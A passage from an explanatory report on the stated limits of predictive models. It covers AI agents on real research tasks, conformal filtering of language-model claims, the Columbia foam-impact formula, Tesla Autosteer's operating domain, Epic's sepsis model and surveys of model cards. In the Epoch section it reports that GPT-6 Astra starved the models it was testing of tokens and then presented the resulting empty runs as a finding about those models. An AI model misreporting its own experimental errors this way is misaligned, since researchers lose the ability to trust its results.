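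A model's range also depends on how the model is run. Current models normally write out their reasoning before they answer. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers 43 benchmarks on which models had to answer without doing so, and frontier models such as GPT-5.5 had a task-completion time horizon of only about three minutes. A range measured with written reasoning would be wrong for a customer who turned it off to save money.

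### Results on real work

A time horizon measured on self-contained tasks may not hold for ordinary work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how OpenAI's agents did on its own researchers' tasks. The agents completed 46% of the tasks that take two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), while the logistic curve in the example gives 87% for a three-hour task. The two figures are for different models, so the gap is only a rough indication. Success also depended heavily on the type of task. The agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

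Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, made a closer comparison by estimating the horizon implied by each model's benchmark scores. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times the task length found in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times that found in Google's. The ratios depend on how benchmark scores are converted to task lengths, and Naam discusses the objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But even if the conversion were off by a factor of 5, the benchmark-based limit would still be more than six times too long.

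The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own work, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round. Staff graded each result against the standard they would apply to a colleague, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could leave the task to the model. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues stress that 65% is still a failed task, because a person would have to find and fix the errors. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a finding about the models.

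*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task in the November round. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%. Yet the two are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, so a customer choosing between them could not have predicted the 17-point difference from the index.

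This may be partly because a combined index hides differences between subjects. For the earlier versions, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but software scores of 164 and 167. However, those two models scored the same on Epoch's work, so breaking the index down by subject would not have predicted the results reliably either. Epoch's test is small and covers one organisation, but it is more relevant for a user whose work resembles Epoch's because it measures the error on the tasks in question.

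### Filtering claims to a chosen error rate

Conformal prediction doesn't require a variable such as difficulty or length. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, adapted it to written answers by deleting the claims most likely to be false. With 99 calibration questions and an allowed error rate of 10%, the method works as follows:

1. The model answers each question, and a program splits the answer into separate claims.
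2. Each claim gets a confidence score, for example the share of further answers to the same question that repeat it.
3. People mark every claim as true or false. The score of the whole answer is the confidence of its most confident false claim, or zero if all its claims are true.
4. The developer sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest and takes the 90th, q.
5. For a new question, the program deletes every claim with a confidence of q or less.

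Suppose q is 0.8 and a new answer about a drug makes five claims, with confidences of 0.95, 0.9, 0.85, 0.6 and 0.4. The user sees only the first three. A false claim can remain only if the new answer's score is above q. By the same rank argument as for blood pressure, the chance of that is at most 10%. The guarantee covers the whole filtered answer, so at least 90% of filtered answers contain no false claims.

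As with intervals, the guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but the answers become less useful. If false claims often have a confidence of 0.97, q is high and the program deletes nearly everything. An answer with no claims left counts as correct, just as an infinitely wide interval always contains the truth. In Mohri and Hashimoto's tests on biographies, factual questions and mathematics problems, the method could guarantee 80% to 90% correctness and still keep most of the original text.

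Deleting claims one at a time can break a mathematical argument, because a later step may depend on a deleted one. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes a method that records which steps follow from which, and keeps a step only together with the steps that support it. On mathematics problems, the method reached 90% correctness by this stricter standard while keeping at least 80% of the claims.

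Another weakness comes from marginal coverage. If a model is very reliable on famous people and unreliable on obscure ones, 90% of all its filtered biographies could be free of errors even though a much smaller share of the obscure ones are. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) extended the earlier method for named groups to written answers, so that the guarantee can hold for each chosen topic. The extended method can also lower the guaranteed rate when a high one would delete too much of the answer, and the stated rate remains valid. This gives the user something close to an error figure for each answer. For example, the user might get a full answer with a 70% guarantee instead of a single sentence with a 90% one.

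All these methods assume exchangeability, which here means that new questions must be statistically like the calibration questions. A company that answers customers' questions about one product can come reasonably close to that by drawing its calibration questions at random from recent ones. This is harder for a public chatbot, because its users ask about this week's news, rephrase a question when they dislike the answer, and find uses for the model that nobody had in mind when the calibration set was made. If the chatbot was calibrated on biographies and someone asks about drug doses, the program still deletes the low-confidence claims, but the 90% guarantee no longer applies to the claims that remain.

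The value of q also applies to only one model, so a developer who updates the model has to collect and label new answers. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know what each customer will ask, so it can supply the filter but not a threshold that suits them all. Each customer has to calibrate the filter on its own questions.

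## Stated limits in practice: Columbia, driver assistance and sepsis prediction

A stated limit protects people only if they know about it and act on it. Investigators and researchers have examined three failures in detail. Before the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, engineers used a damage formula far outside its tested range. Tesla drivers used driver-assistance software on roads and in weather it did not suit. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but in many of them it did not match its published accuracy. The shuttle formula is ordinary engineering rather than a learned model, so its history also shows how much protection a printed range can give by itself.

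### The Crater equation

On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after Columbia lifted off, a large piece of insulating foam from its fuel tank hit the left wing. Engineers at NASA and its contractors had about two weeks to judge whether the damage would let in hot gas when the shuttle returned. For the heat-resistant tiles under the wing, they used a formula with the name Crater, which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives as

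p = 0.0195 (L/d)^0.45 d ρ_p^0.27 (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) ρ_t^(1/6))

The result, p, is the depth of the hole in inches. L, d and ρ_p are the length, diameter and density of the debris, and S and ρ_t are the strength and density of the tile. V is the debris's speed perpendicular to the tile, and V* is the speed needed to break through the tile's coating.

Engineers had adapted Crater from a 1966 equation for the impact of tiny meteoroids on Apollo spacecraft. They normally used it on launch days to decide whether ice on the fuel tank was a threat. Its test pieces were no larger than 3 cubic inches, because nobody believed larger debris could hit the shuttle.

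| Quantity | Range for Crater | Columbia's foam |
|---|---|---|
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density, pounds per cubic foot | 1 to 3 | 2.4 |
| Speed, feet per second | up to 810 | about 700 |
| Diameter, inches | 0.4 to 2.0 | 6 |
| Volume in tests, cubic inches | up to 3 | about 1,200 |

An engineer who checked only speed, density and proportions would have found the foam within the limits, but its width was three times the limit and its volume was 400 times that of the largest test piece. The tests had also used single tiles, whereas the foam could hit several at once.

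### A prediction that rested on an extrapolated constant

Boeing engineers presented their results a week after the launch. In one case in *Orbiter Assessment of STS-107 ET Bipod Insulation Ramp Impact* (Parker, Chao and colleagues, 2003), a piece of foam 20 inches long and 6 inches wide hits the wing at 720 feet per second and an angle of 10°. Its speed straight into the tile is 720 × sin 10°, or 125 feet per second. With V* set at 33 feet per second, the engineers calculated a hole 3.4 inches deep. The tiles in the area were 1.7 to 3.1 inches thick.

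Like the foam's diameter, the value of V* was far outside the range of the tests. The speed needed to break the coating had been 542 feet per second for a piece of 0.11 cubic inches and 208 for a piece of 3 cubic inches. A V* of 33 feet per second is roughly what that trend gives when extended to 1,920 cubic inches, the volume that Parker and colleagues used. The prediction depends heavily on this value. When they doubled V*, the predicted hole became 2.5 inches deep. With the 208 feet per second measured for the largest test piece, the foam would be too slow to break the coating.

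The argument that justifies using a pipe formula for untested pipe widths did not apply to the foam, because V* changes with the size of the debris.

### Why a margin does not carry over

At face value, the prediction meant that the heat of re-entry could reach the aluminium under the tiles. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the engineers discounted it because Crater had predicted deeper holes in the tests than the debris made, and because it did not account for a denser and much stronger layer at the bottom of each tile.

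The dense layer was a physical reason to doubt Crater's prediction for large debris as well as small, although nobody had tested whether the layer would stop a piece this big. Crater's record of overprediction was a much weaker reason, because it came entirely from small pieces. Parker and colleagues put both facts on one slide. Its heading refers to Crater's conservatism, and its last point is that the flight was "significantly outside of test database".

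Overprediction works like a safety factor, but the size of that margin comes from the tests and holds only for the conditions tested. Outside the domain of validity, the tests support neither the formula nor the margin. The board wrote that outside the limits "Crater's precision is unknown".

The engineers did have one full-size comparison, from a 1992 Columbia flight on which a similar piece of foam had apparently left a dent half an inch deep in a tile. With estimated values for that impact, Crater predicts a depth of 0.53 inches, so there was no sign of a margin. The match may be partly luck, because raising the angle of impact by 2° increases the prediction to 1.6 inches.

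The engineers may still have been right about the tiles. The Washington Times (2003) reported that investigators later fired foam at tiles and did so little damage that they ruled out the landing-gear door as the site of the breach. Nobody had that evidence in January, so it doesn't justify the reasoning.

### The wing's leading edge

The fatal hole was in the leading edge of the wing, which is made of panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a hard, heat-resistant composite. Crater does not cover these panels, so the engineers used a similar formula that earlier engineers had checked in 1984 with ice cylinders of about 2.3 cubic inches. The formula's original purpose was to help designers choose the thickness of the panels.

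For debris at 720 feet per second, this formula predicted a penetration depth of 0.23 inches at 15° and 0.28 inches at 20°. The panels were 0.233 inches thick. On one possible path, the foam would have struck the leading edge at 21°, an angle at which the formula predicted that debris would go through the panel.

The engineers set this prediction aside too. They reasoned that foam is softer and less dense than ice, so the panels should withstand it at 21°. They had no tests of foam on the panels to check this against, and some were uncomfortable with the extrapolation. In July 2003, investigators fired a 1.67-pound piece of foam at a panel at 777 feet per second. Warwick, reporting for FlightGlobal, describes a hole 16 inches square that surprised even the people running the test.

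Engineers used the tile and panel formulas outside their tested ranges, got alarming results from both, and argued that the true damage would be smaller. They may have been right about the tiles, but they were wrong about the panels. They could not have determined from either formula which judgement to trust.

Organisational failures made the problem worse. The engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had reservations about applying it to this foam, but he did not consult the more experienced team in California. NASA staff asked three times for pictures of the wing in orbit, which could have replaced the calculation with an observation, but managers declined to obtain them. The board also found that managers never received a full account of the assumptions in the analysis. Columbia broke up on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

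### Operational design domains

Carmakers state limits for automated driving as an operational design domain. In its standard J3016, SAE International, an engineering association, defines this as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system "is specifically designed to function". These conditions can include weather, location, time of day, and features of the road and traffic.

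Other standards aim to make such descriptions consistent. ASAM OpenODD provides a shared vocabulary that computers can process, and the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium has published a best-practice guide. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, draw on both to describe the domain of a system that parks cars automatically. Their conditions have units, like those for a pipe formula:

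- rain in centimetres per hour, where less than 0.25 is light and 0.77 or more is heavy
- fog by visibility in metres, in five grades, the densest being below 60 metres
- surrounding light in lux, from daylight down to an overcast night
- the car's own speed in kilometres per hour

A list like this gives limits that a user can measure, but it doesn't give the error to expect within them. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also adjust the limits by fitting decision trees to simulated drives, much as Sutton and colleagues searched for conditions under which their models of metal oxides were accurate. The published rules still need work, because for some lighting conditions they place a car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour in dry weather both inside and outside the domain.

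### Autosteer outside its intended conditions

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a set speed and a safe distance from the car ahead, and its Autosteer feature keeps the car in its lane. Autopilot is a Level 2 system on SAE's scale, which means the driver must supervise it constantly. Tesla intended Autosteer for controlled-access roads, which have entry and exit ramps and no cross traffic, but drivers could also switch it on elsewhere.

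In 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Teslas that had hit parked emergency vehicles while using Autopilot. Its closing summary, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), covers 956 reported crashes. The agency set aside 489 of them because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was unrelated for some other reason. It sorted the remaining 467 into three groups:

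- 211 in which the front of the Tesla struck something that an attentive driver had time to avoid or to hit less hard
- 145 in which the car left the road where tyres had little grip, for example in the wet
- 111 in which it left the road after the driver had switched off Autosteer by accident

The crashes on slippery roads are the clearest evidence that a stated limit did not work, because NHTSA notes that drivers were using the system in conditions outside Tesla's recommendations. NHTSA grouped the crashes by how they happened rather than by type of road, so the groups don't show how many happened on roads that Autosteer was not intended for. At least one fatal crash happened on such a road. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a Tesla in Virginia that hit a tractor-trailer turning across its path on a rural highway with cross traffic.

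Level 2 systems also require an attentive driver, but attention proved hard to check. In 59 of 109 frontal crashes with enough data, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds. In a review of 135 incidents, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. Yet the drivers in these crashes had met the requirements of Tesla's monitoring system. That system measured hands on the steering wheel, and some drivers found it easy to fool, according to AgriNews (2023). Tesla was therefore enforcing contact with the wheel, which was easy to measure, instead of attention.

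### The recall and what followed

In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in the United States. It disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion but agreed to a software update with more prominent warnings and additional checks on whether drivers were using Autosteer outside controlled-access roads.

Four months later, NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the update was adequate, including whether it dealt with use in environments the system was not designed for. The opening document, another NHTSA *ODI Resume* (2024), lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. It also notes that part of the update takes effect only if the owner opts in, and that a driver can easily reverse it. By January 2026, nearly 99% of the cars had the update, according to figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is a high rate for a recall, but it doesn't measure how well the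 new checks work.

A similar question has come up for Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system. In March 2026, NHTSA moved an investigation of about 3.2 million cars to the stage that usually comes before a recall, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). Electrek says the investigation concerns the system's inability to cope with reduced visibility. To enforce a limit on visibility, a car has to detect when visibility is too poor for its cameras. That is a task for a runtime monitor, and it is much harder than checking a map.

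Robotaxi companies such as Waymo enforce the geographical part of their domain in software. A passenger can't book a trip to an address outside the area the company has mapped and opened for service, and there is no driver to override the restriction. This works because a car can measure its position accurately and compare it with a boundary on a map.

But a car can also fail inside its mapped area. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over violations involving school buses. A news summary published with CBT News' *NHTSA closes probe into Tesla Actually Smart Summon* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished a software fix for the problem. School buses are a normal part of traffic, so staying within the mapped area could not have prevented these violations.

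### Epic's sepsis model

Early treatment of sepsis saves lives, but doctors often find the condition hard to recognise. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a model that gives each hospital patient a risk score every 15 minutes. Epic built it on 405,000 hospital encounters, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

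Epic reported that its sepsis prediction model distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, where guessing would give 0.5. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021).

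Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. With alerts set at a score of 6 or higher, the model missed 1,709 of them, so its sensitivity was 33%. It also raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Only about 12% of those stays involved sepsis, so staff would have to examine about eight patients to find one case.

Much of the gap comes from a disagreement about what the model predicts. Epic identified sepsis by hospitals' billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of US health agencies and excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, a leader of the study, said in the University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition with little clinical value.

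The OECD's first principle for chemical models is a defined endpoint, and the sepsis model shows why the endpoint should be defined before the range of inputs. A model that detects sepsis only after doctors have started treating it can have a high AUROC and still be useless as an early warning.

Another study at Michigan, with 77,000 adults, tested this directly. When the model had only data from before patients received tests or treatment, it did no better than a coin toss, according to Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024). The model was probably picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as orders for tests. An honest statement of its domain would have limited it to patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis, and few hospitals would have bought it on those terms.

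### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the Michigan team had skipped the tuning a hospital must do before using the model, and that a threshold of 6 was too low and would produce too many false alarms. A spokesperson told TechTarget that customers can see the full formula and its inputs, and pointed out that the model would have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed.

The objection to the threshold does not explain the low AUROC, which measures how well the scores rank patients across all thresholds. A threshold above 6 would produce fewer false alarms but would miss more than the 67% of cases missed at 6. Jercich reports that 6 was within Epic's recommended range. The Michigan study itself cites the figure of 183 as evidence of how little the model adds. Staff would have had to handle alerts in about 38 stays for each of those 183 patients.

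The point about tuning is more serious, because it would mean that the published accuracy depended on a step the Michigan team had left out. But tuning would then be a condition of use, which a hospital needs to know about before it relies on the figures. According to a 2026 review, Epic's customers could still choose between using models as supplied and adapting them to their own data.

Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients in which its system was associated with 4% lower mortality from sepsis. This addresses whether patients do better in hospitals that use the alerts, which is possible even if the model ranks patients poorly. The association could also have other causes, such as better sepsis care in general.

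### Later studies and a new version

That review, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* by Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), combined three studies of the original model at 11 sites. The pooled AUROC was 0.65, and no site reached Epic's lower figure of 0.76. Nine of the sites were hospitals in a single network. Among these, the AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at both hospitals where fewer than 5% did. Malcom adds in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A hospital could check these conditions before buying the model, but their link to its performance became known only years after its release.

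Performance also depended on the setting and on how researchers counted successes. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (2024), Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues studied 145,885 visits. The model's sensitivity was 14.7% when the alert had to come within six hours of the onset of sepsis.

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. The new version did better in all four, and its results agreed with the developer's.

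| Version | Source of the figures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Epic | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Original | Wong, Otles and colleagues | 0.63 |
| Original | Patel and colleagues, 11 sites | 0.54 to 0.72 |
| Original | Wong, Currey and colleagues, four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 |
| Second | Epic | 0.83 to 0.86 |
| Second | Wong, Currey and colleagues, four systems | 0.82 to 0.92 |

The new version also comes with a limit that resembles one in an engineering handbook, with two conditions that a nurse can check at the bedside. Epic recommends ignoring scores from a patient's first hour if no complete blood count, a common laboratory test, is available yet, because those scores varied too much in its own tests.

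That limit excludes the 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system, that met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour without a blood count. The share was highest at Michigan, where a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only 42% of all cases. Michigan's AUROC of 0.82 also covers only the patients inside the limit.

Tuning did not make the scores comparable between hospitals. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of eligible cases, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed one of 37. At those thresholds, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the system. Because all four systems had tuned the model, the study provides no evidence about an untuned copy. The accuracy figures may also be too high, since an alert can prompt doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis.

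### Different failures, different remedies

Columbia's engineers knew that the foam was outside the test data and wrote this down, but they overrode the stated limit. A clearer table would therefore probably not have changed their decision. They lacked an agreed procedure for cases outside the limits. A rule requiring an inspection in such cases would have given the requests for pictures much more weight.

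Tesla stated limits on the use of its driver-assistance system but did not enforce them. Drivers had little reason to think about the limits once the automated steering had engaged, and NHTSA found that the system encouraged drivers to trust it too much. A software check can enforce a limit on road type much more reliably than a manual can, provided the driver can't switch the check off.

The limits of the original sepsis model were not adequately stated. A hospital could compare its patients with those in Epic's data only if it knew which differences mattered, and it also needed to know that the model's accuracy depended on a particular definition of sepsis. Enforcing limits could not have helped, because there was no suitable condition to enforce. The practical remedy was to test the model locally, which Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend even for the improved version.

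The three cases also provide different kinds of evidence. The sepsis studies followed every eligible patient, including those for whom the model worked, so they can measure how often it fails. The investigations of Columbia and Autopilot began with accidents, so they can show that a certain kind of failure happens and how, but not how common it is, because there are no accident reports for launches on which engineers kept Crater within its limits.

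It is also hard to say what would have happened if people had respected the limits. More detailed simulation programs existed for the foam impact, but Boeing and NASA had not approved them because matching them to test data would have taken too long. Without Crater, the engineers would have had no approved calculation. Setting it aside would have helped the crew only if that had led someone to inspect the wing and NASA had then managed a rescue or repair, which the board considered possible but not certain.

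The Autopilot crash data lacks the number of miles people drive with the system on each type of road and in each kind of weather. Without it, 145 crashes on slippery roads could reflect a high risk per mile or simply a lot of driving in the rain. The number of crashes is also uncertain, because Tesla's cars mostly report crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record. The count of 20 crashes after the recall has the same weakness. A fair test of the new checks would compare crashes per mile on roads outside Autosteer's intended domain before and after the update.

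## What model cards and other documents say about scope

Most users learn about a model's limits from the document its developer publishes with it. This is usually a model card, a short description of the model's intended use, performance and limitations. The idea came partly from electronics, where manufacturers publish measurable limits for even the cheapest parts.

### Datasheets for electronic parts

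A datasheet for an electronic part often lists both recommended operating conditions and absolute maximum ratings. The manufacturer specifies how the part will perform within the recommended conditions. Exceeding the maximum ratings may permanently damage the part. Between these two limits, the part should survive, but the manufacturer does not specify how well it will work.

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, reprint the datasheet for a family of capacitors, which are parts that store electric charge. It includes:

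- an operating temperature from −40 to +85 °C
- a capacitance within 20% of the nominal value, measured at 20 °C and 120 hertz
- a surge voltage for each working voltage, such as 20 volts for a 16-volt part
- a test in which the part spends 2,000 hours at 85 °C and full working voltage, after which its capacitance has changed by at most 20%
- a multiplier for the alternating current the part may carry, which is 1.78 below 50 °C and 1.0 at 85 °C

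The datasheet also shows how performance varies inside the range. For a narrow 16-volt capacitor, the impedance (resistance to alternating current) can be six times as high at −40 °C as at 20 °C. A designer can plan for this increase if the part must work in the cold. The small print still disclaims any warranty or liability.

Gebru and colleagues suggest several reasons why datasheets became universal in electronics. Nobody designing a circuit would buy a part without one. A manufacturer that fails to exclude a use may be liable if the part fails in that use. Engineers have also agreed on standard tests, with more than ten international standards for types of resistor alone. These pressures were much weaker in machine learning, where people often used data without knowing its limitations and it was hard to trace harm back to a dataset. Gebru and colleagues wrote a list of questions that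 dataset creators should answer, and called for a similar document for trained models.

### The parts of a model card that concern scope

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card, a one- to two-page document about a model. The intended-use section names the tasks and users the developer had in mind and lists out-of-scope uses. The factors section lists what could change the model's performance, such as the people it is used on, the camera or microphone, and the lighting. Developers list the factors they believe matter separately from those they tested, and explain any difference. The card then gives the error for each tested factor and for combinations of them, with confidence intervals if possible.

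Mitchell and colleagues based the out-of-scope field on warning labels for food and toys and on the disclaimers in electronic datasheets. Datasheets also state operating ranges, such as a capacitor's temperature range. The closest equivalent in a model card is the list of factors and the errors measured for each, which appear in other fields. A card that lists out-of-scope uses but gives no errors by factor therefore has disclaimers but nothing equivalent to an operating range.

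"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes a sample card for a smile detector. The card breaks down error rates by age and gender, and at the chosen threshold they range from roughly 4% to 14%. The model's predictions that a person is smiling are wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. The card also lists camera type, lens type, lighting and humidity as factors that may matter, but these were not tested because the photographs had labels only for age and gender. The card therefore doesn't state how dark a room can be before the detector becomes unreliable.

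The other sample card describes a model from Perspective API, a service that estimates how likely people are to find a comment toxic. The first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better, so errors measured on one version cannot be assumed to hold for the next. The test data was made from templates and, according to the card, covers only a small set of very specific comments.

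### Which limits a user can check

The Perspective card contains the out-of-scope statement "Not intended for fully automated moderation." The table compares it with the capacitor's temperature range and two other statements from the same paper on model cards.

| Statement | How a user can check it | Error stated inside the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitor: −40 to +85 °C | With a thermometer | Yes, with changes at low temperature |
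| Example for a text model: not for texts shorter than 100 tokens | With a program that counts tokens | No |
| Perspective: not for fully automated moderation | By inspecting how the website's staff work | No |
| Smile detector: not for detecting emotion | By finding out what people use the output for | No |

A thermometer reading of 90 °C is enough to tell whether the capacitor is outside its range, but it is harder to tell whether a website's moderation is fully automated. A moderator who approves 1,000 of the model's decisions an hour spends an average of 3.6 seconds on each, and the card doesn't specify how much review is enough. Nobody can check the condition by looking at a comment either, because it concerns what the website does with the score.

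The statement is still useful because human review can catch some of the model's errors, somewhat like a safety factor. But the card doesn't help a website decide how many moderators to hire.

The limit of 100 tokens is easy to enforce, but it is only an illustration and comes without error rates for texts of 50, 100 or 200 tokens. With a real limit, a user would need those figures to tell whether accuracy falls sharply at 100 tokens or the developer picked a round number.

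*Building Trust* (2024) uses "scope" to refer to problem reports rather than accuracy. The paper proposes a scope field for known problems that the developer can't or won't fix. Its sample entry describes a language model with no protections and puts prompt injections (malicious instructions inserted into the text a model reads) out of scope. This helps security researchers know which reports the developer will reject, but it doesn't show which questions the model answers correctly.

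### What surveys of model cards have found

The largest survey, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), covers all 74,970 models that Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, hosted in October 2022. Only 32,111 of them (43%) had a model card, but these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The team used keywords to identify the sections in each card.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
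|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Many of the sections that did exist had little to do with a domain of validity. An automated topic analysis found performance results in 26.9% of the evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards. These results were usually averages over a whole test set. Of the sections on uses, 8.1% mentioned improper or out-of-scope uses. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89.2% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, for example that the model is not intended for production.

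The results look much better in a more recent survey, *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025), which found evaluation metrics in more than 90% of 100 Hugging Face cards and out-of-scope uses in roughly 60%. Documentation may have improved in three years, but the two surveys can't show a trend because their methods differ. Liang and colleagues included every card on the site, many of them very short, and looked for particular sections. Mamirov and colleagues chose their cards to cover a range of models and counted a topic as present even if the card mentioned it only superficially.

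Any such count is uncertain because section names vary. In those 100 cards, information about use appeared under 97 different headings. A keyword search will miss some of them, and a user in a hurry might too.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, surveyed the 500 most downloaded open-weight foundation models on Hugging Face in January 2026. These are general-purpose models that anyone can download and run. Of the 500, 498 had a model card and 376 had fields on safety, but only 106 (21.2%) referred to an acceptable use policy, which lists uses that the developer forbids.

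The 21.2% would rise to about 40% if it included Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba that makes up 19.2% of the sample. Alibaba has published a use policy for Qwen, but the team didn't count it because neither the cards nor the licences mention it. The stricter count is probably the better guide to what users see, since someone who reads only the card wouldn't know the policy exists.

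A use policy states what a developer allows, which is different from a model's domain of validity. A model may be highly accurate at a task its developer forbids, such as writing malicious software, and useless at one the policy allows. The policy also may not be binding. Chae and colleagues point out that standard open-source licences, which cover 61.4% of the models, grant such broad rights that they often override separate restrictions on use.

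The same team found that safety sections often consist of general warnings, such as that a model may generate harmful content, without describing the tests behind them or the conditions in which the problem occurs. A warning that applies equally to every request doesn't help a user tell which requests are risky.

Even model cards that have been praised can fail to explain which factors affect a model's accuracy, and without those factors a user cannot tell which conditions to check. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared guidelines on AI ethics with ten real cards, five of which earlier studies had praised. All ten described the training data, the testing or the results, but the study found no explanation of these factors in any of them. The original model card format has an explicit section for them. Ten cards are too few for a reliable percentage.

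### What counting sections can show

A survey of this kind can show that information is missing. If a card has no evaluation section, and no results under another heading, readers can't learn the model's error from it. But a section's presence is weak evidence that its contents are correct or useful. Model-building software had automatically written 542 of the 639 environmental impact sections that Liang and colleagues found.

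Scoring systems can also leave out accuracy. Mamirov and colleagues developed a scorecard in which out-of-scope uses are worth 3% of the total, and several large AI companies score about 80%. The scorecard has items for jailbreaks, hallucinations and energy use, but none for the model's accuracy on its intended task. A high score therefore doesn't mean users can find out how often the model will be wrong.

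Someone has to test a model on both sides of a stated limit to learn whether the limit is right. In the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues, the network was almost as accurate outside its written position limits as inside them. Those limits are detailed and have units, so a survey would have counted them as good documentation.

There is less evidence on whether cards change what people do. In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team measured how downloads changed from the three weeks before to the three weeks after, and compared this with the change for 92 similar models. Downloads of the first 26 models rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% in the comparison group. Downloads of the other 16 rose by 29%, with a 95% confidence interval from 11%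 to 48%, while the comparison group showed no significant change.

The team suggests that the Thanksgiving holiday hid an effect in the first batch. This explanation is not very convincing, because the three weeks after the second batch also included Thanksgiving. With so few models, the difference between the batches could easily be chance. Even a clear rise in downloads would show only that cards attract users. To test the effect on scope, researchers would give some users a card with a stated limit and others a card without it, then count how often each group used the model outside that limit.

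*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 66,909 models on Hugging Face and found that popular ones had longer cards with more code examples and links. But among the 500 most downloaded models, Chae and colleagues found almost no relation between downloads and the number of safety-related terms in a card. These results are compatible, because users may value instructions for running a model more than a description of its risks. Well-funded teams may also produce both better models and longer cards. Neither study suggests that the market rewards model developers for stating limits the way the electronics market does.

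### Hospital models and chemical models

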